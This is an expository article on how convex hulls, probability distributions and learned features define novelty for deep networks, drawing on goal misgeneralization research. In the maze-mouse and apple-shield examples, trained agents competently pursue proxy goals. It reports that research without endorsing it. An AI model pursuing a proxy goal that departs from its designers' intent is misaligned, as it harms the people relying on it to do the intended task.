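# Interpolation, extrapolation and what counts as out-of-distribution for deep networks

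## Two claims about novelty and the terms they use

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the function does well on a set of examples. The examples may be labeled photographs or, in reinforcement learning, episodes in which a program acts and collects rewards. The network is meant to be used on inputs that were not among the examples. Researchers call doing well on such inputs generalization, and since at least the early 1990s they have disputed how far it extends.

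Two claims recur in this dispute. The first is that new points almost always lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so a network is always extrapolating. The second is that novel situations lie outside the training distribution, so good results in training give no assurance about them. The two are easy to confuse because both suggest a new point beyond the edge of a cloud of training data, but the cloud stands for the convex hull in the first claim and the training distribution in the second.

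### A finite sample and a probability distribution

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make the claim about hulls in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For the four corners of a square, it is the filled-in square. The paper defines interpolation as a new point falling inside this hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as a new point falling outside it. It claims that on any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, interpolation "almost surely never happens". An image has one dimension for each colour channel of each pixel, so even the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, have 3,072. The authors support the claim with a theorem about random points and with counts on real image collections.

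Unlike that definition, the claim about distributions depends entirely on probability. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from, and the deployment distribution is the one that a system's inputs come from in use. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define out-of-distribution generalization as good performance on test data from a distribution other than the training distribution. This definition concerns the source of the data, which does not change with the number of samples drawn.

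A new point can count as extrapolation by the hull definition even when it comes from the same distribution as the data. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers at random between 0 and 1. Their convex hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. If we draw one more number the same way, each of the 1,001 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest and equally likely to be the largest, so the new number falls outside the hull with probability 2/1001, or about one time in 500. In high dimension, if Balestriero and colleagues are right, a new point falls outside the hull nearly every time.

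A point can also lie inside the hull but be very unlikely under the distribution. The pixel-by-pixel average of two images of handwritten digits lies inside the hull by definition, but François Chollet notes in the "Fundamentals of ML" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that it is usually not a valid digit. A distribution over handwritten digits therefore gives it almost no probability.

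*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive regression models, describes the relation between a sample and its domain in terms of a limit. A finite sample never covers the whole domain, but if the sampling is faithful, the covered part grows towards the whole as examples accumulate. If the sampling is not faithful, the covered part either converges on something smaller than the domain or reaches all of it with the wrong frequencies. More data therefore closes the gap only when the sampling is faithful.

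Researchers disagree about what counts as "out-of-distribution". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some reserve the term for inputs from entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the question as a statistical test of whether a single input came from the training distribution or from some alternative. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) observes that no test can always get this right if the supports of the two distributions overlap (a distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability).

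A benchmark can also be called out-of-distribution for reasons that have little to do with where its inputs lie. *TabularMath* (2026) turns mathematics problems into tables of inputs and outputs, and in its out-of-distribution split a learner sees examples with low outputs and must predict high ones. On the school-level word problems from GSM8K, 96.2% of the test queries have a higher answer than any in training. Yet in 82.3% of them, every input lies within its training range.

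Researchers usually measure generalization with an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which deliberately draws new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A good score supports predictions about further draws from that distribution, but it supports predictions about deployment only to the extent that deployment resembles training. For this reason, Chollet's chapter recommends test data as similar as possible to the data the model will receive in production. In a high-dimensional i.i.d. test, almost every example is an extrapolation in the hull sense, even though none is out-of-distribution in the probability sense.

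### What "interpolation" means

The word "interpolation" makes things worse, because the literature uses it for at least two other things besides membership of the hull.

In statistical learning theory, "interpolation" often describes the fitted function. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, call a method interpolating if its predictor returns the given label at every training point, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i. A prominent example is the nearest neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. The rule also labels points far outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this sense with their own.

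Both senses of interpolation apply to one of the schemes that Belkin and colleagues analyse. It divides the convex hull of the training points into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) with training points at their corners, and inside each one it predicts a weighted average of the corner labels. Outside the hull there are no corner labels to average, so the scheme sets the prediction to one half.

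Chollet uses "interpolation" in yet another sense. In his account, natural data fill only a thin, curved, connected part of the space of possible inputs, called a manifold. For example, one handwritten digit can morph into another through a series of images that all still look like digits. A network learns an approximation of this manifold, and interpolating means moving along it from known examples to a new one nearby. A convex hull includes the straight line between any two examples, but that line generally leaves the manifold.

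Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, shows the conflict exactly with a small example. Two artificial neurons respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at its own preferred value. As the quantity changes, the pair of responses traces a curve in the plane. If two points on that curve are the training data and the points between them are the test data, every test point lies between the training points in the underlying quantity but outside their convex hull in the neurons' responses. This is because the hull is the straight line segment joining the training points, while the test points lie on the curve.

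So a network may interpolate in the sense of having zero training error, yet extrapolate at a point outside the hull of the training data in pixel space, and still reach that point by interpolating along the learned surface. Ruis, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a blog post that reproduces the paper's first experiments and borrows its title, quotes David Hume on long controversies in which the disputants attach different ideas to the same terms. That seems to be happening here. From here on, interpolation and extrapolation mean inside and outside the hull unless otherwise stated.

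### The mouse and the cheese

We can use a maze to ask these questions about goals as well as predictions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated mouse learns by reinforcement to find its way through randomly generated mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. (In the earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was in the upper right.) After training, the mouse runs straight to the cheese. This behaviour fits the intended goal, "go to the cheese", but it fits "go to the corner" almost as well. The second is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training and different behaviour elsewhere. We can distinguish the two goals only in a maze where the cheese is not in the usual corner.

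If the mouse then runs skilfully to an empty corner, it shows goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with rewards for the intended goal competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from two other failures. In specification gaming, the designers reward the wrong thing, whereas the mouse's reward was correct throughout. In a capability failure, the system stops doing anything sensible.

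In their example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns to do so by following an expert. When the experimenters flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and collects one penalty after another. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. To attribute a "goal" to the network, Shah and colleagues require only that its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that it has desires.

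*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied their paper, stresses that the phenomenon can also occur without reinforcement learning. The language model Gopher was given ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When it was then given the problem 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?"

### Three inferences that fail

If nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data, being outside it can't distinguish the inputs that cause trouble for a model from the rest. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes, and they ask for better geometrical definitions. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk summed up LeCun's position as "in high dimensions, everything is extrapolation", but it doesn't follow that all new inputs are equally novel. Balestriero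 and colleagues give no reason to think, for example, that a maze with the cheese moved is no stranger than any other unseen maze.

Training data can fail to determine a model's goal even on inputs that are in distribution. Suppose the cheese sits away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. Those mazes are in the support of the training distribution, and in them the reward favours the cheese. A perfectly trained mouse would have to go for the cheese there, since ignoring it lowers its average return. But real training is imperfect. If the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so a procedure that accepts anything within 0.01 of the best score can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result: when the share of training mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the tolerance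 of the optimization, some policy counts as good enough in training and pursues the proxy in deployment. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which solutions the network and the learning algorithm favour, which the theorem does not address.

Shah and colleagues found a case of this kind in a small grid world, where an agent gathers apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present. The agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for shields, so the information that apples were the goal was in the training data. In longer episodes, after the monsters had been destroyed, it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples as a result.

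The last inference is the converse, that training tells us nothing about an input if it is novel, and the mouse at the empty corner is a counterexample. It found its way there through a maze it had never seen. Its response to the moved cheese is not arbitrary either. In a variant by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape. Nobody had specified this preference, but it was regular and came from training. The regularity can be more complicated than the pursuit of a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the networks from the original cheese experiments and found that it headed for the old cheese corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

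### Five ways for a maze to be novel

Each of these inferences uses one notion of novelty to answer a question that belongs to another. There are five to keep apart:

- Position relative to the convex hull: a maze is novel if no weighted average of the training mazes reproduces it, as with a fresh maze that has the cheese in its usual corner and one wall in a new place.
- Probability under the training distribution: a maze is novel if the training generator would seldom or never produce one of its kind, as with cheese in the bottom-right corner when the generator puts it outside the top left once in 10,000 mazes.
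- Distance in learned features: a maze is novel if the network's internal activity on it lies far from its activity on the training mazes, as might happen with a maze that has hardly any walls.
- New combinations of familiar parts: a maze is novel if it joins properties that the mouse has met only separately, as when training had large mazes with the cheese in the corner and small mazes with the cheese anywhere, and the test is a large maze with the cheese anywhere.
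- Separation of the intended goal from a proxy: a maze is novel if going to the corner does badly by the standard of getting the cheese, as when the two lie at opposite ends.

The hull notion is especially coarse here, because any maze that is not an exact copy of a training maze lies outside the hull, wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present each maze to the mouse as a grid of zeros and ones. A weighted average of training mazes has a 1 in a given entry only if every maze with nonzero weight has a 1 there, and the same holds for 0. A training maze can therefore contribute to the average only if it matches the new maze in every entry.

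Probability and goal separation are harder to tell apart, since in this example the rare mazes are mostly the ones that separate the goals. But a rare maze does not have to separate them. The generator may almost never place the cheese two steps short of the corner, on the only path that leads there, yet in such a maze a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese as fast as any mouse could. Conversely, if the generator scattered the cheese at random in half of all training mazes, mazes with the cheese far from the corner would be common, and they would separate the goals as sharply as before.

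## Outside the convex hull of the training data

Inspection is enough to show that a new maze of zeros and ones lies outside the convex hull of the old ones. Photographs have graded pixel values, so a new photograph could in principle be a weighted average of thousands of earlier ones, and researchers have to compute whether it lies inside the hull.

### The membership test

Let the training points be x₁ to x_N, each a list of d numbers, and let z be the new point. Then z lies in the hull if some weights λ₁ to λ_N meet three conditions:

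- λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N = z
- λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1
- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

All three conditions are linear in the weights, so finding the weights is a linear program, a standard kind of problem with fast solvers. A linear program normally optimizes some quantity, but here any solution will do, so Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set that quantity to zero and check only whether the constraints have a solution. Their printed version leaves out the third condition, without which the test would accept every point on the infinite line through two training points instead of only the segment between them.

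Ruis uses a variant that finds the weighted average of training points closest to z and returns its distance from z. The distance is zero if z is in the hull. Otherwise it measures how far outside z lies, which a yes-or-no test would not show.

If no weighted average of the training points equals z, then z lies farther out than every training point in some direction. Sometimes that direction is a single pixel. For example, if one pixel of a new photograph is brighter than the same pixel in every training photograph, no average of the training photographs can reproduce it. More often the direction combines many pixels. Intuitively, this is why a new point is unlikely to fall inside the hull in high dimension. Each added dimension brings more directions in which the point might be the most extreme, and one such direction is enough to put it outside.

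Checking whether a new point lies in the convex hull of the training data is uninformative when there are more dimensions than points. A hundred points in a thousand-dimensional space lie in an affine subspace of at most 99 dimensions, and a new point will almost surely fall outside it. Barbiero and colleagues call the hull "ultimately useless" in this case. The standard image datasets, however, have more points than dimensions. CIFAR has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so it makes sense to ask how many training points are needed for the hull to contain a new one.

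### How many points it takes

Balestriero and colleagues give a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to one as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below that. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

They attribute the theorem to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, *On the Shape of the Convex Hull of Random Points*. That result appears to concern a very different question, whether all N points are corners of their hull, with none inside the hull of the rest.

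We can check the printed version with a short covering argument. Suppose p is a weighted average of training points in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Then p·p is the same weighted average of the products p·xᵢ, so at least one product is no smaller than p·p. This means that p lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that xᵢ. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the big ball's. The N smaller balls cover the hull, which therefore fills at most N/2^d of the big ball. With d = 100 and N = 10¹³, a new point has a chance of at most about 10⁻¹⁷ of landing inside the hull, whereas under the printed theorem these values would be near the transition from zero to one.

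The same bound shows where 2^(d/2) comes from. Each of N points has a chance of at most N/2^d of falling inside the hull of the others, so the chance that any of them does is at most N²/2^d, which stays small while N is well below 2^(d/2). *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) proves a bound of this form, showing that fewer than √(α·2^d) random points in the ball are all corners of their hull with probability above 1 − α. Asking whether any of the points falls inside the hull of the others is different from asking whether one new point does, just as with shared birthdays. Among 23 people, it is more likely than not that some pair shares a birthday, but a newcomer has only about a 6% chance of sharing one with any of them.

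The probability that a single new point, drawn uniformly from the ball, falls inside the hull of N such points equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) credits Pivovarov (2007) with the result that this share rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around N = d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100.

A direct estimate for d = 100, which is not in any of these papers, lands close by:

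1. The share of the ball's volume within radius r of the centre is r¹⁰⁰. Half of all points therefore lie farther out than 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993.
2. Take a point at that radius and cut the ball with a flat slice through the point, at right angles to the line from the centre. If every training point were on the inner side of the cut, the hull would be too, and the point would be outside it. So at least one training point must lie in the small cap beyond the cut.
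3. The cap's share of the volume is (V₉₉/V₁₀₀) times the integral of (1 − t²)^49.5 from t = 0.993 to 1, where V₉₉ and V₁₀₀ are the volumes of the unit balls in 99 and 100 dimensions. The ratio is about 4 and the integral about 10⁻⁹⁶, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶.
4. To expect even one training point in the cap, we need about 2 × 10⁹⁵ of them.

This is only a minimum, since a hull that encloses the point also needs training points on its other sides. Estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe are around 10⁸⁰.

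The ball is an extreme case because nearly all its volume lies near a surface that curves everywhere. Other shapes need fewer points, but still far more than 10¹³. Ruis quotes the theorem with Gaussian data (each coordinate drawn from a bell curve) instead of the ball, and the cut argument works there too. A typical point in 100 dimensions is ten standard deviations from the centre, and the chance that a given training point lies beyond the cut is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The rows for the cube and the simplex (the higher-dimensional relative of the triangle) come from applying results in Frieze and colleagues to d = 100. Those results are limits for large d, so the figures are only orders of magnitude.

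| Where the points come from | Points needed at d = 100 |
|---|---|
| Ball, by the formula in Balestriero and colleagues | 10¹³ |
| Ball, by the cut argument | at least 10⁹⁵ |
| Ball, by Pivovarov's threshold | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Gaussian, by the cut argument | at least 10²³ |
| Cube, by the threshold of about 2.14^d | 10³³ |
| Simplex, by the lower bound of about 1.78^d | at least 10²⁵ |

So the error makes the paper's case look weaker than it is. The cube is perhaps the closest of these models to images, because pixel values lie between fixed limits, and in CIFAR's 3,072 dimensions its threshold is around 10¹⁰¹⁵. But none of these shapes closely resembles a collection of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar, so whether the conclusion holds for real data depends on the experiments.

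### Which dimension counts

One objection is that images only seem high-dimensional. Photographs of a rotating cup may have thousands of pixels each, but if only the angle varies, a single number is enough to identify each photograph. The number of variables needed to describe the data is its intrinsic dimension, while the number of coordinates is its ambient dimension. If natural images have a low intrinsic dimension, new ones may fall between old ones.

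Balestriero and colleagues test this with three kinds of artificial data, using 500,000 random trials to estimate the chance that a new point lands inside the hull. The first kind is Gaussian data in two to seven dimensions. The number of points needed to hold the probability steady grows exponentially with the dimension. Ruis reads off about ten points for an even chance in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. The second kind is data on a curve that winds through the same spaces. Its intrinsic dimension is always one, but the required number of points grows in much the same way. For the third kind, they place a four-dimensional Gaussian in a flat slice of a higher-dimensional space, and the required number doesn't grow as they add dimensions to the space.

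The relevant quantity is therefore a third one, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. A new point on the circle never lies in the hull of other points on it, however many there are, because the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points. A straight segment also has one intrinsic dimension, but a new point on it nearly always falls between two old ones. The rotating cup is like the circle, because blending two views gives a double exposure rather than a view from in between.

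The experiments go up to only seven dimensions, and the claim about more than 100 relies on the trend continuing. The paper also tested higher dimensions on real images, taking patches from the centre of images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (a large set of photographs) and counting how many test patches lay in the hull of the training patches. The share fell exponentially as the patches grew, and was negligible long before they covered the whole image. The largest patches had 147 coordinates, under 1% of an ImageNet image. Testing patches instead of whole images can only understate how often test images fall outside the hull, since any weights that reproduce a whole image also reproduce every patch of it.

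### Hulls in learned features

One could still argue that the network interpolates in its own features, the numbers its internal layers compute from the image, rather than in pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network whose last layers describe each image with 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and again counted the test images inside the hull. For comparison, they did the same with a network that had random weights and with random linear mixtures of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for each number of dimensions.

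| Collection | Random mixtures of pixels | Untrained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

Nearly all test images fall inside the hull with ten features, and nearly all fall outside it with 30. Adding features can only move points out of the hull, so the shares inside are even lower with all 512. Training clearly raises the share inside only on MNIST, where the 14% figure is uncertain by 12 points either way. On ImageNet, which the network was trained on, its features put somewhat more test images inside the hull than random mixtures of pixels do at ten dimensions, but far fewer at 20 and 30. The paper's explanation is that the features behave more like Gaussian data than the pixels do.

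Bonnasse-Gahot reaches the opposite result in a different space. He compresses the activity of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The compressed space has few dimensions, and fewer for better models, and most test samples lie inside the hull of the training set there. Both findings can be right, because stretching or rotating a space leaves hull membership unchanged, but bending the space can change it, and an autoencoder can bend it. Points are also more likely to fall inside the hull in low dimensions, as the columns for ten features show. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the data set and the choice of coordinates, and no choice of coordinates seems neutral.

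Two-dimensional plots don't reliably show whether a point lies outside the hull of the data either. Balestriero and colleagues took the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular visualization methods. Many corners appear among the others in the plots. A researcher looking at a similar plot of a network's features could easily conclude, wrongly, that new points fall between old ones.

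### Ordinary test images are outside too

Balestriero and colleagues infer that today's models are extrapolating and that, since some of them outperform people, extrapolation need not be avoided. Both claims are correct under their definition. The second can mislead, because people who worry about extrapolation are usually thinking of inputs of a kind absent from the training data, whereas these test images come from the same collections as the training images.

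Krueger and colleagues had already drawn the connection in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). They define extrapolation as going outside the convex hull and, citing a 2009 textbook by Hastie and others, note that generalization requires it "even in the i.i.d. setting" when data have high intrinsic dimension, because the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near the boundary. They illustrate this with points on a circle, which also shows that generalization can require extrapolation without high intrinsic dimension.

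The point about the mazes therefore applies to photographs too. Krueger and colleagues mention a recognition model that misclassified cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. New photographs of a cow in a field and a cow on a beach are both outside the hull of the training photographs. But the model's success on the first gives no reason to expect success on the second, which lacks the grass the model relies on, and calling both "extrapolation" hides this difference.

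Krueger and colleagues use convex hulls whose points are whole distributions. Suppose the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals. The hull of the sources is the set of all mixtures of them. A model's average error on a mixture is the average of its errors on the sources, weighted by their shares of the mixture, so it can't exceed its error on the worst source. This guarantee doesn't hold for the hull of individual inputs, because a network's error at the average of two images is not the average of its errors at each. Their method aims to handle shifts beyond these mixtures, more extreme than any difference between the sources.

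In low dimension, some test points fall inside the convex hull of the training inputs, so researchers can compare how well a classifier does inside and outside it. Barbiero and colleagues did this on 109 public data sets with between 2 and 3,758 features. They trained three standard classifiers, none of them a deep network, and computed F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.82 on test points inside the hull and 0.78 outside. A support vector machine scored 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82.

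Points outside the hull were harder, by four to nine hundredths. The gap is real but modest, and I would not attribute it to the hull itself, because in low dimensions points outside it also tend to lie where training data are sparse. The paper notes that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull but near training examples than on one inside the hull in an empty region.

### Distance from the hull

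If nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull, the natural fix is to measure how far outside it lies. The polygon formed by a thousand evenly spaced points on a circle contains no other points of the circle, but none of them is farther from the polygon than five millionths of the radius. It would be unreasonable to count such points as novel.

Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, reports that most test images in standard collections lie "considerably outside" the hull, unlike the points on the circle. In a longer 2021 version, he finds that all test images lie outside it, at varying distances, both in pixels and in wavelets (an encoding of an image by its patterns at different scales). He also computed the change that would bring each test image to the surface of the hull. These changes significantly affected the content of the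 images, and their directions corresponded to distinctive features, so the images lie outside the hull because of something a viewer can see in them.

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, extends the claim to a 64-dimensional feature space learned by a ResNet and describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". A yes-or-no test of hull membership doesn't measure that extent. Pixel values are bounded, so the possible images fill a cube, and the hull takes up only part of it. Test images lie a limited distance outside the hull, whereas the far corners of the cube contain images unlike any in the dataset.

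He also argues that good performance on the training data does not determine what a model does outside the hull. His proof concerns polynomials. For example, x and x + 0.001x²⁰ differ by at most 0.001 between 0 and 1, yet at x = 2 the first gives 2 and the second about 1,051. A polynomial needs a higher degree to change outside the hull while staying nearly the same inside it. Once the degree is high enough, infinitely many polynomials nearly agree inside the hull and disagree outside it.

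Yousefzadeh concludes that controlling a network's behaviour outside the hull requires surplus parameters, and that training must then select a good extension from the many possible ones. The second claim seems better supported, since the first relies on an analogy between a polynomial's degree and a network's size. Either way, networks must succeed on test images partly because of how they are built and trained, since fitting the training data does not determine their output on those images.

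Distance from the training set is a better measure than membership in its convex hull, and there is some evidence that it tracks errors. Bonnasse-Gahot finds that measures of proximity to the training set relate more closely to accuracy than hull membership does. But distance depends on the choice of coordinates just as much as membership does. Yousefzadeh observes that two images can be close in pixels and far apart in features, or the reverse.

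A small distance does not mean that a situation is harmless, either. Moving the cheese in one of the mouse's training mazes from the usual corner to the opposite one changes two entries in the grid of zeros and ones, so the new maze is √2, or about 1.4, away from a maze the mouse has already solved. An ordinary fresh maze that differs from its closest training maze in 20 entries is about 4.5 away. The fresh maze is about three times as novel by this measure, but the mouse that learned to run to the usual corner will find the cheese in the fresh maze and miss it in the altered one.

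## Rare, unseen and shifted inputs: the definition by probability

The definition of novelty by probability compares how often inputs occur in training and in deployment. An input is novel if the training distribution produces it never, rarely, or much less often than the deployment distribution does. By contrast, the distance between two mazes doesn't depend on how often the generator produces either of them.

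Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in training and Q(x) its probability in deployment. The density ratio is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), so an input with a ratio of 50 is 50 times as common in deployment as in training. If a quantity varies continuously, as brightness does, any exact value has probability zero, so P and Q are instead densities, meaning probability per unit of length, area or volume.

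In statistics, covariate shift means that P and Q differ but the right response to each input stays the same. An example is a mouse that should still fetch the cheese when the cheese moves about more in deployment. If the mouse should now avoid the cheese, the right response to the same maze has changed, and knowing how often each maze occurs does not help. Some machine learning papers use the term more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any change that leaves the correct label intact, such as a move from handwritten to typed characters, and contrasts it with "semantic shift", the arrival of new classes. Here the term has its statistical sense.

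An input outside the support of the training distribution P has zero probability, so more sampling would never produce it. An input of low probability is in the support, but a training set of ordinary size may contain few or no examples of it. An input's absence from the training set therefore doesn't show whether its probability is zero or only low. Often the input has neither zero nor low probability in training, but is more or less common in use.

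### What a low training loss guarantees

Suppose that a model's average loss on input x is ℓ(x), which is never negative. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same in training and deployment, and only the weights on the inputs change:

- Training loss: L_P = Σ P(x) ℓ(x)
- Deployment loss: L_Q = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ w(x) P(x) ℓ(x)
- If W is the largest density ratio, then w(x) ≤ W for every x, so L_Q ≤ W · L_P

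Deployment loss is therefore at most the largest density ratio, W, times the training loss. The second line requires P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is above zero. If deployment contains anything outside the training support, W is infinite and there is no bound.

Suppose a situation has probability 10⁻⁶ in training and 10⁻² in deployment, and a model has an average training loss of 10⁻⁵, where a failure has loss 1 and a success has loss 0. The density ratio is 10,000, so the bound on deployment loss is 10,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1. If the model fails every time in this situation, the failures add only 10⁻⁶ to its training loss, a tenth of the total, but add 10⁻² to its deployment loss, a thousand times the whole training loss.

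The actual loss stays below 0.1 because reaching the bound would take a loss of 10 every time the rare situation occurred, and a failure here has a loss of only 1. The loss can reach 10 in language models, which train on the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct next word. It is 10 when that probability was about one in 22,000.

The same reasoning bounds a model's failure rate in one kind of situation. If the situation has probability p in training, failures in it contribute p times the failure rate to the training loss L_P, so the failure rate is at most L_P/p. In the example, this bound is 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 10, which is no constraint because a failure rate can't exceed 1. A training loss of 10⁻⁵ constrains only situations that make up more than one in 100,000 training inputs. The table applies the bound to some invented kinds of maze.

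| Kind of maze | Probability in training | Probability in deployment | Density ratio | Highest possible failure rate on these mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few walls | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.002% |
| Cheese in the bottom-right corner | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 1,000 | 10% |
| Cheese in the centre | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cheese beside the start | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 100% |
| Two pieces of cheese | 0 | 10⁻³ | infinite | 100% |

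Mazes with the cheese beside the start are exactly as common in deployment as in training, so there is no shift for them, but the mouse may still fail on every one. The density ratio governs the average loss, while the guarantee for a particular situation depends on how common it was in training. Knowing that a rare situation is "in distribution" is therefore almost no help in predicting how the model will behave in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use similar arithmetic in their existence theorem about mice that pursue the corner instead of the cheese.

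An i.i.d. test is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a situation occurs once in a million inputs, a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including it, and a training set of a million examples has a 37% chance of missing it. If the situation then makes up 1% of inputs in deployment, a system that receives 1,000 inputs a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

The model may still handle rare mazes well because of what it learned from common ones, but showing this requires evidence other than the training loss.

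### The probability of what?

Every figure in the table is for a kind of maze, not an individual maze. If a generator decides whether to place each of 100 possible walls by an independent coin flip, every maze has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the most ordinary-looking one is as improbable as the strangest. We can therefore call an input rare only after saying which class of inputs we are counting it in.

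Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed makes up 1/2,000 of the data and each cat breed 1/20. A model that captures the frequency of breeds will rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. For someone who wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats, only the species should count. Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of out-of-distribution is "ultimately user-defined".

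Fixing the share of inputs to exclude doesn't determine which inputs to exclude. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into 95% regular points and 5% outliers. With a bell curve, we could cut off both tails, one tail, or a thin slice in the middle.

A second distribution, describing where the unfamiliar inputs come from, would make the question well-posed. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) set out the standard argument in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If an input comes from either the familiar distribution P_I or the unfamiliar distribution P_O, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is unfamiliar rises with the ratio P_O(x)/P_I(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat one that thresholds this ratio, which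 depends on P_O(x) as well as P_I(x).

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why the distribution of unfamiliar inputs also matters. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the familiar curve, an input at −3 is about twelve times less probable than an input at 2. But the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e²ˣ⁻², which is about 0.0003 at x = −3 and about 7 at x = 2. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the input at −3 is almost certainly familiar and the input at 2 is probably unfamiliar.

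Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In this example, a detector that flags inputs with low density under the true distribution of familiar data scores about 0.86, by a direct calculation that is not in the paper. Li and colleagues observe that a wrong model of the familiar data, with its centre moved far to the left, does better. It ranks inputs as stranger the further right they are, as the ratio does, and scores 0.92.

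In practice, nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues tried giving a classifier an extra class for such inputs. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

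### Text, where nothing has zero probability

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every string, even gibberish, gets a non-zero probability. If we use the model's distribution in place of the training distribution, no text is outside the support.

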